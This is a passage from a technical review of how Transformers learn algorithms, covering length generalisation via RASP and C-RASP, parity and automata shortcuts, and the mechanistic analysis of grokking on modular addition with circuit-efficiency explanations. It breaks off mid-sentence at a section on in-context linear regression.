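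*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a task with a short RASP program need not be easy to learn. A small Transformer might find a short program by chance, but a large one with random weights mixes many computations together. This is a fair objection to the idea that simple programs are easy to find, but it does less to weaken the conjecture itself, which covers only networks that already do well at their training lengths.

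A more serious problem is that a RASP-L program for a task may exist even if nobody has found one. RASP-L lacks a complete formal definition, so it is hard to prove that no such program exists.

### C-RASP makes the conjecture provable

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) used an exactly defined language, C-RASP (Counting RASP), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. Programs in C-RASP can count the positions so far that meet some condition. They can also add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the true-or-false results.

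For example, a C-RASP program can check whether brackets balance. At each position, it subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones. It then counts the positions where the result is negative, and accepts the string if there are none and the final result is zero. For "())(", the results are 1, 0, −1 and 0, so the program rejects the string because of the −1, even though the final result is zero.

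Huang and colleagues let C-RASP programs use positions in two ways. A program can check whether a position falls at a regular interval, such as whether it is even, or it can check the token a fixed distance back, such as whether the previous token is an "a". It cannot use other facts about position, such as which token is halfway through the input.

They proved that an idealised learner will length-generalise on any task that has such a program. For each length n, the learner considers the Transformers that give the right output on every input up to length n/2, and picks one with close to the lowest score on a measure of complexity that includes the number of layers and heads and the size of the weights. Once n is large enough, the chosen Transformer is also right on every input up to length n.

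The proof is somewhat similar to the Occam bound. If a C-RASP program exists, the limit on complexity leaves the learner only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner rejects it when the training data reaches that length, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

We can also prove that some tasks have no C-RASP program. Suppose one person has the first half of an input and another has the second half, each N tokens long. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, the first person only has to send a few counts for the second to finish the computation. Each count up to N takes about log₂ N bits, but copying a string of N random bits requires sending all N. So no C-RASP program can copy arbitrary strings of every length, and a similar argument rules out adding numbers of every length in the usual format.

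To test the predictions, Huang and colleagues trained Transformers on inputs up to length 50 and measured accuracy at lengths 101 to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, the results matched the theory. They also tested 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of these languages and proved that the other four had none. The networks length-generalised only on the 13 languages with C-RASP programs.

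One of the four languages looks very easy. Its strings contain the letters a, b and e, and a string belongs to the language if its last letter other than e is b. A person would scan back from the end past the e's. C-RASP cannot do this because the run of e's can be longer than any fixed distance. Transformers can represent a solution to this and every other task in these experiments, so the theory explains something that expressive power alone does not.

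The researchers chose the training settings by trying increasingly complex ones until a network did well at lengths up to 100. Their results therefore show that training can find a general solution, but don't show that every run will. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) has since reported the same pattern on regular languages across different random starting weights. After training on strings up to length 200, its networks stayed accurate at lengths up to 500 for languages in C-RASP, while accuracy fell steadily for the others.

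### Why parity is hard

Parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) is also outside C-RASP. As the number of 1s grows, the result of a comparison such as "there are more than ten 1s" changes only once, while parity changes with every additional 1. Roughly speaking, a program with a fixed number of comparisons therefore has too few to compute parity on long strings.

A Transformer with one layer can compute parity at any fixed length. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) describes a construction in which an attention head averages all the bits, which gives the number of 1s, and an MLP layer converts this number into odd or even. The MLP layer has to handle every possible count separately, so it needs more neurons for longer strings. It also needs more precision, because the answer changes with each additional 1, while the averages for neighbouring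 counts differ by 0.01 at length 100 and by only 0.0001 at length 10,000.

Zhou and colleagues' Transformers could not even fit the training data for parity, but Liu and colleagues trained some that computed parity with more than 99% accuracy on new strings of length 100. A likely reason is that Liu and colleagues gave the network the correct answer at every position in the string, while Zhou and colleagues gave it only the final answer. When Liu and colleagues hid many of the intermediate answers in a harder task, their Transformers did worse.

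The networks that learned parity at length 100 were less accurate when the share of 1s was further from half, the usual share in training. Liu and colleagues suggest that these networks count the 1s and then compute parity from the count, so they fail on counts that were rare or absent in training. In random strings of 100 bits, the count is between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. A million such strings would almost certainly include none with 80 or more 1s, so training would not correct the MLP layer's errors on those counts. Accuracy also varied with the number of 1s as this explanation predicts, but the researchers did not trace the whole computation through the weights.

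### Shortcuts to automata

Parity is a simple example of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. Its state at step t is q_t = δ(q_(t−1), σ_t), where σ_t is the input at that step and δ is the rule. Running the machine one input at a time takes T steps for T inputs, but a Transformer usually has far fewer than T layers.

Liu and colleagues proved that about log T layers are enough to simulate any finite automaton on T inputs. The layers combine the inputs before working out the states. Suppose each input either flips a switch or leaves it alone. Any two inputs in a row have the same effect as a single input (two flips, for example, leave the switch alone), so a layer can replace each pair with its combined effect. Eight inputs become four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds, and a hundred inputs take seven. The method works for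 every automaton because inputs kept in order can be grouped in any way without changing the result.

For many automata, the number of layers a Transformer needs does not grow with the length of the input. Krohn and Rhodes proved that these automata can be built from counters that wrap round and memory cells that an input can reset. A single Transformer layer can simulate either component, so the depth depends only on the number of states. The exceptions include a machine that tracks the order of five objects as they are rearranged in any way. A Transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width could simulate these exceptions only if the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ were equal, which most researchers doubt.

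Liu and colleagues call these solutions shortcuts and found that ordinary training can produce them. They trained Transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of length 100. For every automaton, the best of 20 networks was more than 99% accurate on new strings, although training was unstable and many runs did worse. Each network trained on at most a million strings. Even with two input symbols, there are about 10³⁰ possible strings of that length, so a lookup table cannot explain the results.

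The researchers could see part of the method in one case, an automaton that moves left or right along a line and stops at the ends. Some attention heads picked out the most recent time the automaton had reached an end, as the shortcut in their proof also does. They do not claim that the other networks follow their proofs.

The shortcuts' accuracy on parity and on a bracket-matching task fell sharply on strings longer than those used in training. Shifting the position numbers at random during training helped, so unfamiliar positions were part of the problem, but the networks still made errors. Recurrent networks, which update a state one input at a time, did not have this problem.

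If Liu and colleagues are right about parity, their networks learn a program that counts the ones in a string and then uses a lookup table to convert the count to a parity. The same two steps apply to every string. At length 100, the table needs only 101 entries, one for each possible count, while there are about 10³⁰ possible strings. This would explain a low held-out loss at the training length. But training fills in only the entries for counts that occur in the training data, so the program can fail on longer strings.

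A network can come closer to the step-by-step rule if it writes down the state after each input. Another option is to change the architecture, and *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes looped Transformers that run for more rounds on longer inputs. On tasks such as parity, copying and addition, they generalised better than other methods to inputs longer than those in training.

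### How long must the training inputs be?

By 2026, C-RASP had become the standard way to study length generalisation, and *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls it the most predictive approach its authors know of. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C*-RASP, that also covers growing vocabularies. The guarantee for C*-RASP, like that of Huang and colleagues, applies to an idealised learner. Real training uses a sample of the possible inputs, and nobody has proved that gradient descent finds the solution the idealised learner would choose.

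The guarantees also apply only to Transformers with a learned vector for each position or no position information. Zhou and colleagues found worse length generalisation with rotary encodings, another common way to represent positions.

The guarantee holds once the training inputs are long enough, but *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* reports a proof that no algorithm can calculate the required length for every C-RASP program. Researchers have proved an exponential bound on this length for a version of C-RASP with limited precision, but in experiments Transformers often generalise after training on quite short inputs.

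Suppose the task is to accept a string only if its number of 1s is even and no greater than k. A C-RASP program can do this by checking whether the number is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to k, so the guarantee covers the task for any fixed k. The guarantee does not cover ordinary parity, which sets no limit on the number of 1s, even though the two tasks have the same answers for every string of up to k characters. If a network trains on strings of up to 50 characters, parity and the version with k = 50 therefore have the same answers on all its training data and on held-out strings of the same lengths. A low held-out loss at those lengths is not evidence that the network has learned a rule that works at every length.

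## What did a Transformer trained on modular addition learn?

Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can check a network's answer to every one. A very small Transformer can learn the task, which makes it practical to analyze its internal computations. Researchers have described one such network in enough detail to write its method as a formula, remove parts of the formula from the network, and track how the method developed during training.

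### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small Transformers to fill in missing entries in tables of arithmetic and other operations. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. One run used division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. The network got almost all the training entries right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out entries stayed close to chance until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect. The held-out loss rose for much of that time.

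Power and colleagues named this delayed jump grokking. Later researchers have set their own thresholds for it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), for example, counts a run as grokking if held-out accuracy first passes 95% at least 500 epochs (passes through the training data) after training accuracy reaches 100%.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. When the training set held 25–30% of the entries in a table of ways to rearrange five objects, removing one more percent of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition. The numbers formed a loop, in which repeatedly adding 8 traced out a path. This suggested that the network had learned the structure of the task, but the plot didn't show how it computed an answer.

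### The network and its training run

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the computation for a Transformer with a single layer.

| Part of the experiment | Setting |
|---|---|
| Input | Three tokens: a, b and "=" |
| Output | A score for each of the 113 possible answers, read at the "=" position |
| Residual stream | 128 entries at each position |
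| Attention | 4 heads, with 32 entries in each query, key and value vector |
| MLP layer | 512 neurons, which set negative values to zero |
| Training data | 30% of the 12,769 pairs |
| Training method | AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1 |
| Length of training | 40,000 epochs, with one update per epoch |

These dimensions give the network about 226,000 weights, far more than it needs to store about 3,800 answers. AdamW is a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. With these settings, weight decay also shrinks every weight by 0.1% at each update, which on its own would halve a weight in about 700 updates.

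Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but held-out loss remained high for thousands of epochs. Around epoch 10,000, held-out loss fell abruptly and held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The final held-out loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with about 4.73 (log 113) for a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

### Numbers as angles

The numbers 0 to 112 can be placed evenly around a dial, about 3.19° apart, with 60 at 191.2° and 70 at 223.0°. These two angles add up to 414.2°, which is the same direction as 54.2° because a full turn is 360°. The number at 54.2° is 17, which is also 60 + 70 modulo 113, since 130 − 113 = 17. The results match because a full turn covers 113 marks, so removing a full turn from the angle is equivalent to subtracting 113 from the sum.

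The numbers can also go round the dial in a different order. At frequency k, each increase of 1 moves the number forward by k marks instead of one. The angle for a number a is then w_k × a, where w_k = 2πk/113 in radians. At frequency 14, for example, 60 is at 156.1° and 70 is at 242.1°. These angles add up to 398.2°, which is 38.2° past a full turn. At this frequency 38.2° is the position of 17, so the answer is again 17. Because 113 is prime, no two numbers share a mark at any frequency from 1 to 112. Frequencies k and 113 − k are mirror images, which leaves 56 different ones.

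The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on the circle. Nanda and colleagues describe the method in four steps.

1. **Look up the angles.** For a few frequencies k, the embedding supplies the cosine and sine of two angles, α = w_k a and β = w_k b.
2. **Add the angles.** The attention and MLP layers use two identities from school trigonometry:
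   - cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
   - sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β
3. **Compare the result with every possible answer c.** Each answer has its own angle, γ = w_k c, and a third identity gives cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ.
4. **Add up the frequencies.** The score, or logit, for c is roughly proportional to the sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Step 2 multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input, so it needs the nonlinear parts of the network. Step 3 is easier because cos γ and sin γ for each answer are the same for every sum, so the network can store them as fixed weights in a matrix.

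For the correct answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113. Either way, the angle is a whole number of turns, so every cosine equals 1, its maximum.

### Why one frequency is not enough

The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The next table gives the rounded cosines for 60 + 70, with all five frequencies weighted equally. In the trained network, the weights differ somewhat between frequencies.

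| Answer c | Frequency 1 alone | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.998 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.90 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

With frequency 1 alone, 18 scores almost as well as the correct answer, 17, because they are next to each other on the dial. Choosing another single frequency only changes which wrong answers sit next to 17. At frequency 14, those are 25 and 9, and each scores 0.998.

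Combining frequencies works because different wrong answers score close to the correct one at each frequency. For example, 25 scores high at frequency 14 but very low at frequency 35. When all five frequencies are added together, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, at 2.59 each, so the correct answer leads by 2.41. With one frequency it leads by only 0.0015.

That tiny lead would be enough to get every answer right if the network picked the highest score, but a low loss requires a probability close to one for the correct answer. To turn the lead into a difference of 10 between scores, the network would have to multiply a single cosine by about 6,500, but the five-frequency total by only about 4. Larger scores generally need larger weights, which weight decay penalizes.

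### Finding the steps in the weights

The evidence for step 1 comes from a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a constant plus waves at the 56 frequencies, and an arbitrary list usually contains all of them. Nanda and colleagues applied the transform to the embedding matrix and found sizeable waves at only six frequencies. Five of these, which they call the key frequencies, also played a significant part in the rest of the network.

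The attention layer computes some of the products needed in step 2. At the "=" position, each head divides its attention between a and b, with less than half a percent going to the "=". The share that goes to a rises and falls as a wave in the two numbers. The head multiplies this share by value vectors that also contain waves, which gives the products the identities need. Two heads form products this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The remaining two heads pass on all five frequencies and in effect make the embeddings larger, so the MLP layer apparently has to form the rest of the products.

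Most MLP neurons respond mainly to a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula made of sines, cosines and their products at one frequency accounts for over 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. The neurons' effects on the scores are also separated by frequency. For example, the 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 affect the scores almost entirely through the sine and cosine at that frequency.

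For step 3, Nanda and colleagues studied the matrix that converts the 512 neurons into 113 scores. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, reproduce it with an error below 0.55% of its size. They then measured what the neurons supply to each pattern. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were

44.6 cos(w₁₄a) cos(w₁₄b) − 43.6 sin(w₁₄a) sin(w₁₄b).

The identity for the cosine of a sum requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. Across the ten patterns, the sine or cosine of the summed angle accounted for 93.2% to 98.2% of the variation. The sum of five cosines in step 4 accounted for 95% of the variation in the more than 1.4 million final scores (113 answers for each of the 12,769 inputs).

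### Removing and keeping frequencies

Waves in the weights might be a by-product that has little to do with the network's answers. To rule this out, Nanda and colleagues changed the network's internal values and measured the loss again. This is a causal intervention, called ablation when the change removes something.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
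| Keep only the ten sine and cosine patterns from the MLP layer | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the scores with a sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten patterns and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Without the ten patterns, the network did worse than uniform guessing. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. If the network were using a lookup table, its stored answers for an arbitrary set of sums should not concentrate in five frequencies, so deleting those five should leave most of the table intact.

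The interventions also show that the formula performs slightly better than the network it describes. The network's loss is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, and the sum of five cosines has about a fifth of that, so the network must also contain something that makes its answers a little less confident. In a self-review attached to his original write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda acknowledges that he and his colleagues did not fully understand some details of even this model. The parts the formula leaves out are small, and removing them doesn't hurt performance, so they don't undermine the conclusion that the cosines produce the right answers.

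Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights gave similar results. Each used three or four key frequencies, which differed from network to network. Removing the key frequencies raised the networks' losses to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the other frequencies lowered their losses.

The sum of cosines matched the scores less closely in some other experiments. It accounted for only 64% of the variation in the scores of a network trained on 80% of the table, and 71% to 74% in some networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Nanda and colleagues still concluded that every network that used weight decay and generalised correctly had learned some version of the method.

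### Three phases of training

The network's held-out accuracy jumped suddenly around epoch 10,000. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could check earlier copies of it for the same method. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before the jump.

**Restricted loss** is the loss after removing everything from the scores except a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It is low if the trigonometric method already works, even if other parts of the network outweigh its effect on the full scores.

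**Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data after removing only the key frequencies from the scores. It is low if the network can still produce its training answers without the trigonometric method.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat and low | Flat and high | Starts to fall | Rises |
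| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Continues to fall | Levels off |

At the end of the first phase, the network didn't need the key frequencies for its training answers. Over the next 8,000 epochs it came to depend on them more and more, although neither ordinary loss changed. Held-out accuracy stayed low then because the memorised part was still adding scores that are useless for unseen pairs. The sum of the squared weights fell throughout circuit formation, then dropped sharply during cleanup, when the memorised part disappeared. The jump in accuracy therefore came after most of the algorithm was in place.

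A reader of Nanda's write-up suggested instead that the network might look up each input in its memory and use a fallback method only for inputs it didn't find. The fallback could then improve for a long time without affecting the training answers. But this makes it hard to explain the rise in excluded loss, which concerns only pairs that the network had already memorised. The network's answers to those pairs were also coming to depend on the new method. Nanda replied that memorisation is probably a matter of degree, with all the training answers fitted a little better or worse, but he had not tested this properly.

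These measures depend on knowing the final solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying how networks work internally, notes that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism, then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could not use theirs to predict when the jump would happen.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, found a similar delay with a test that doesn't require knowing the key frequencies. They trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. At intervals, they fitted a new output layer to the hidden layer's values, using only the training pairs. In all 20 runs, the new output layer reached 90% held-out accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own did. Over the period they chose in advance, the network's held-out accuracy rose from zero to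 above 90% while its training loss varied by less than 8%.

They also trained a one-layer Transformer on addition modulo 89 and 113. Its training loss rose as its held-out accuracy approached 100%, though it still got every training pair right whenever they checked. Unusually, their training method gave every update a fixed size, however small the gradient, so the weights could keep changing when the loss was flat. They proved that features and accuracy can improve while the loss stays nearly constant for networks with specially constructed starting weights, but not for networks with random ones.

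### When does grokking occur?

In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, the amount of training data affected whether and when the network generalised. With 10% or 20% of the table, the network memorised the training pairs and had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. With 30% to 50%, it grokked. With 60% or more, held-out loss fell early in training, and the networks still learned the trigonometric method without grokking. There was also no long delay on addition modulo 401 with 30% of the table, which is about 48,000 pairs.

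Grokking, a late jump in accuracy, is a reason to look inside a network, but it isn't evidence of a program by itself. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts by comparing new inputs with stored examples. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

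Researchers disagree about the role of weight decay in grokking. Nanda and colleagues' one-layer networks never grokked without some form of regularisation, meaning training methods that discourage complicated solutions. Without weight decay, the excluded loss didn't rise either, which suggests that the algorithm never formed. Dropout worked in place of weight decay in some runs, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not. Yet Power and colleagues' million-step run on division used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the bursts of instability that sometimes occur in such long runs have an effect similar to regularisation.

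More recent work indicates that weight decay is not required for every kind of grokking, but may be required for the Fourier algorithm in particular kinds of network. In the mathematical model in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), delayed generalisation can happen without weight decay, and regularisation can change the delay or prevent the model from reaching the target accuracy. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) reports that in two-layer networks trained on modular addition, weight decay acts as a threshold for the Fourier structure to form.

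Too much weight decay is also harmful. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps the outcomes of 7,560 training runs of a small network on addition modulo 23, covering 84 learning rates and 90 weight decay strengths. Four of the runs illustrate the possible outcomes.

| Learning rate | Weight decay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.00003 | Memorisation: right on the training pairs only |
| 2.36 | 0.00012 | Grokking: right on training and held-out pairs |
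| 1.43 | 0.00125 | Forgetting: learned the training pairs, then lost them |
| 28.7 | 0.00019 | No fitting: never learned the training pairs |

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) summarises a similar result from an experiment by Manir and Rupa. Too little weight decay left the network with memorised answers, and too much prevented it from forming the representation it needed. Deeper networks did better in some cases and failed in others, depending on whether training remained stable.

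Whether generalisation is delayed also depends on the task. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), all 20 Transformers trained on modular multiplication grokked, but on sparse parity, a version of parity in which only a few particular bits count, training and held-out accuracy rose together. For modular addition and multiplication, the delay grew in line with the logarithm of a ratio between weight sizes, so networks whose memorised solution had relatively large weights took longer to generalise.

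### Existence, explanation and generality

This network is very strong evidence for the existence claim, that some trained networks contain a learned program. It applies the same few steps to every pair of numbers, and repeats them at five frequencies. The first step is a small lookup table, since the embedding has to store a position for each of the 113 numbers, but it doesn't store an entry for each pair, and everything after it is calculation. Specifying which five of the 56 possible frequencies it uses takes about 22 bits, far fewer than a table of the training answers needs.

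The result also shows that a learned program can be very different from one a person would write. A person might add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, but the network does not make that comparison or subtraction. The exact description of its method is still open to argument. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) mentions a later claim that networks trained on this task carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

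The interventions are stronger evidence than the waves that the procedure explains the network's answers. Keeping only the key frequencies is enough for a low loss, and removing them makes the network worse than random guessing. The excluded loss shows that, by the end of training, the network also uses this procedure to produce the training answers. A single procedure therefore explains why both the training and test losses are low. The alternatives raised at the start fit much less well. If the network used a collection of heuristics, removing one should cause errors on only some inputs. Interpolating between stored answers would not require products of sines and cosines in the proportions given by the trigonometric identities.

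Neither result is much evidence of how often Transformers learn programs. Nanda and colleagues chose a tiny network and a task that a single circuit can solve, and the analysis still took a lot of manual work. Modular addition also suits the method unusually well, because its numbers wrap around like angles. Nanda has since written that people often overrate the result. He thinks its main value is in proving that researchers can reverse-engineer a non-trivial algorithm from a trained network.

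Power and colleagues' original experiments give a reason not to generalise from modular addition. One of their tables followed the rule x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which is barely longer to write down than modular addition. Even with 95% of the table as training data, the network memorised the entries it saw but had not found the rule by the time training stopped.

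## How could gradient descent find a short program?

One small Transformer learned a compact procedure for modular addition, but another never learned x³ + xy² + y, a rule almost as short. A theory of how training finds programs should explain both results, as well as how small changes to continuous weights can produce a program at all.

### The representation problem and the search problem

Programs are discrete, so there is nothing halfway between a program with a plus sign and the same program with a minus sign. Gradient descent, however, adjusts continuous weights, and it only works because a small change in the weights makes a small change in the output. The representation problem is to work out which weights carry out which program.

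A network could add the scores from a stored table to those from a general rule. For one held-out sum, the table alone would favor a wrong answer by 10 points, and the rule alone would favor the right answer by 10 points. If the rule's share of the total rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the network's answer changes from wrong to right when the share passes one half. Both procedures are running just before and just after that point, so the change in its answer does not mark a switch from one program to the other.

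Degeneracy, which means that some changes to the weights have no effect on the output, may partly explain how gradient descent could find a short program. Inactive neurons are one source of degeneracy, and they let the effective size of a program vary across weight space.

There are 2⁵⁰⁰ strings of 500 bits, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, so nobody would have time to find a 500-bit program by trying them all. No computer can run Solomonoff induction either. Yet the network that learned modular addition needed only 40,000 updates. Each update followed the local slope of the loss, and the loss has no term for program length.

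The loss is a simple function of the network's outputs. With squared error, moving the outputs in a straight line towards the correct answers lowers the loss all the way. The difficulty is that training changes the outputs only through the weights, and the available changes to the weights may not move the outputs along that line. One speculative idea is that programs with shared parts lie close together in weight space, with simple programs on the way to complicated ones. If so, training could build a program in stages without searching through a list of candidates.

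### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason why a network would replace a memorised solution that already fits its training data. They trained with the objective

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × P²,

where P is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of weight decay.

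Suppose a circuit already gets every training answer right. Its prediction loss on an example is log(1 + Σe^(−m)), where the sum is over the wrong answers and m is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's score. Doubling all the scores doubles every m, so the loss still falls. But larger scores usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening the first and weakening the second.

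For this to produce grokking, the general circuit also has to develop more slowly than the memorizing one. Varma and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers, one correct on all inputs and the other only on the training inputs. Gradient descent adjusted the strength of each table.

| General solution | Held-out loss |
|---|---|
| More efficient and slower to learn | Falls late, as in grokking |
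| Less efficient and slower to learn | Stays high |
| More efficient and equally fast to learn | Falls together with training loss |

In the first case, the memorising table needed a norm of 2 to produce a score of 1, and the general table needed a norm of 1. Each table's norm grew as its strength to the power 1/1.2. If g and m are the strengths of the general and memorising tables, the weight penalty is proportional to g^(5/3) + 4m^(5/3). For a fixed total score g + m on the training data, this penalty is smallest when (g/m)^(2/3) = 4, so g is 8 times m. If the two tables were equally efficient, the penalty would be smallest when g and m were equal, and the right and wrong answers would tie on held-out inputs.

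The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to cause grokking. Both of its "circuits" are lookup tables, so it is not evidence that real networks meet the conditions.

### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues explain why a general circuit would be more efficient by considering what happens when an example is added to the training set. A general circuit that already gives the right answer doesn't need to change, but a memorising circuit has to store the new answer, which increases the norm of its weights. As the training set grows, the norm needed for a given score therefore rises for the memorising circuit and stays constant for the general one.

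With only a handful of examples, memorisation should be cheaper. If P_mem(D) is the norm that memorisation needs for D examples, and P_gen is the norm that the general method needs for the same scores, the critical dataset size D_crit is where

P_mem(D_crit) = P_gen.

Weight decay favours the general method above this size and the stored answers below it. The value of α should not affect D_crit, because α multiplies both penalties equally, but it can affect how long the change takes.

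This may help explain the failure on x³ + xy² + y. Varma and colleagues note that when there are few possible inputs, memorizing all of them may still take smaller weights than the general circuit. The table for that rule has only 9,409 entries, and a Transformer may need large weights to compute the rule. The general circuit might also take too long to form, and we can't tell from the failed run which explanation is right.

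### Making a network return to memorisation

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer Transformers trained on addition modulo 113. To measure the norm needed for memorisation, they trained networks on random answers, so that there was no rule to learn. They compared these with networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric method. For a given score, the memorising networks had a larger norm when trained on more examples, but the others did not. The norm also varied considerably with the random starting weights.

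In one experiment, Varma and colleagues took networks that had trained on the whole table and answered every sum correctly, then continued training them on a small part of it. The networks still got all the sums in that part right, but when it contained fewer than a certain number of examples, their accuracy on the rest of the table fell sharply, often to almost zero. The researchers call this ungrokking. As they had predicted, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the number of examples at which accuracy fell. Results were broadly similar on nine other tasks.

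These networks already had a working program, and training replaced it with stored answers. This is hard to reconcile with a general preference for short programs. With about 800 to 1,000 training sums, the networks reached intermediate accuracy, which suggests that the program and the stored answers needed about equally large weights. Yet a table of 900 answers takes about 6,100 bits, far more than the 500 bits allowed earlier for the rule written as code. Weight decay favors small weights, which correspond only loosely to short code.

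Under the theory, a run could also end with neither solution dominant. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random weights on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. In at least six, accuracy rose late in training but ended at only a moderate level. Others stayed at that level for millions of epochs before they generalised fully.

The critical dataset size, D_crit, also depended on where training started. A network starting from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach 70% held-out accuracy, while networks that already had the general method kept that level with 800 to 1,000. If training always found the most efficient solution, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues accept that a single value for D_crit is an oversimplification.

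### Does it depend on weight decay?

The main weakness of the theory is that networks can grok without weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports this for modular arithmetic, in networks whose weight norm kept growing while they learned to generalise. It concludes that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is essential for grokking.

The growing norm is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. A circuit is efficient if its weights are small relative to the scores it produces, and without weight decay the network can always lower its loss by raising its scores. Its norm would therefore tend to grow even if an efficient circuit were taking over. But if an efficient circuit does take over without weight decay, something else must favour it. Varma and colleagues suggest a bias in gradient descent itself, which would add to the effect of weight decay, but they did not test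 this.

Stronger weight decay makes networks generalise sooner. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a formula to 297 runs that grokked. In it, the time to generalise is proportional to λ^(−0.64), where λ is the strength of weight decay, so doubling λ would cut the time by about 36%. Increasing the fraction of the data used for training had an even steeper effect, and larger networks did not generalise faster. But more data does not always help. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) mentions experiments on parity in which networks generalised from smaller datasets but failed to learn a larger one in the time allowed.

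*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) summarises a related account by Musat, in which a network that is grokking moves among weights that all fit the training data perfectly, towards those with the smallest norm. Musat's other result links the smallest possible weights to Kolmogorov complexity in looped Transformers. If training gets close to those weights, this would connect grokking to short programs.

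It is also unclear how far circuit efficiency applies to language models. Varma and colleagues expect these models to contain many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. A sudden jump in performance requires a gap between an inefficient solution that is learned quickly and an efficient one that is learned slowly. With many solutions in between, improvement could be gradual.

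### Remembered tasks or a general method

In modular addition, the table and the rule both fit the training data perfectly. In-context linear regression is a useful comparison because the general method fits the training data slightly worse than memorization does. The Transformer sees a sequence of examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, then has to predict y for a new x. Every y in a sequence equals w · x plus noise, for some hidden w that the network must infer from the examples.

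Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, drew the hidden w for each training sequence from a fixed pool. They compared their networks with two methods:

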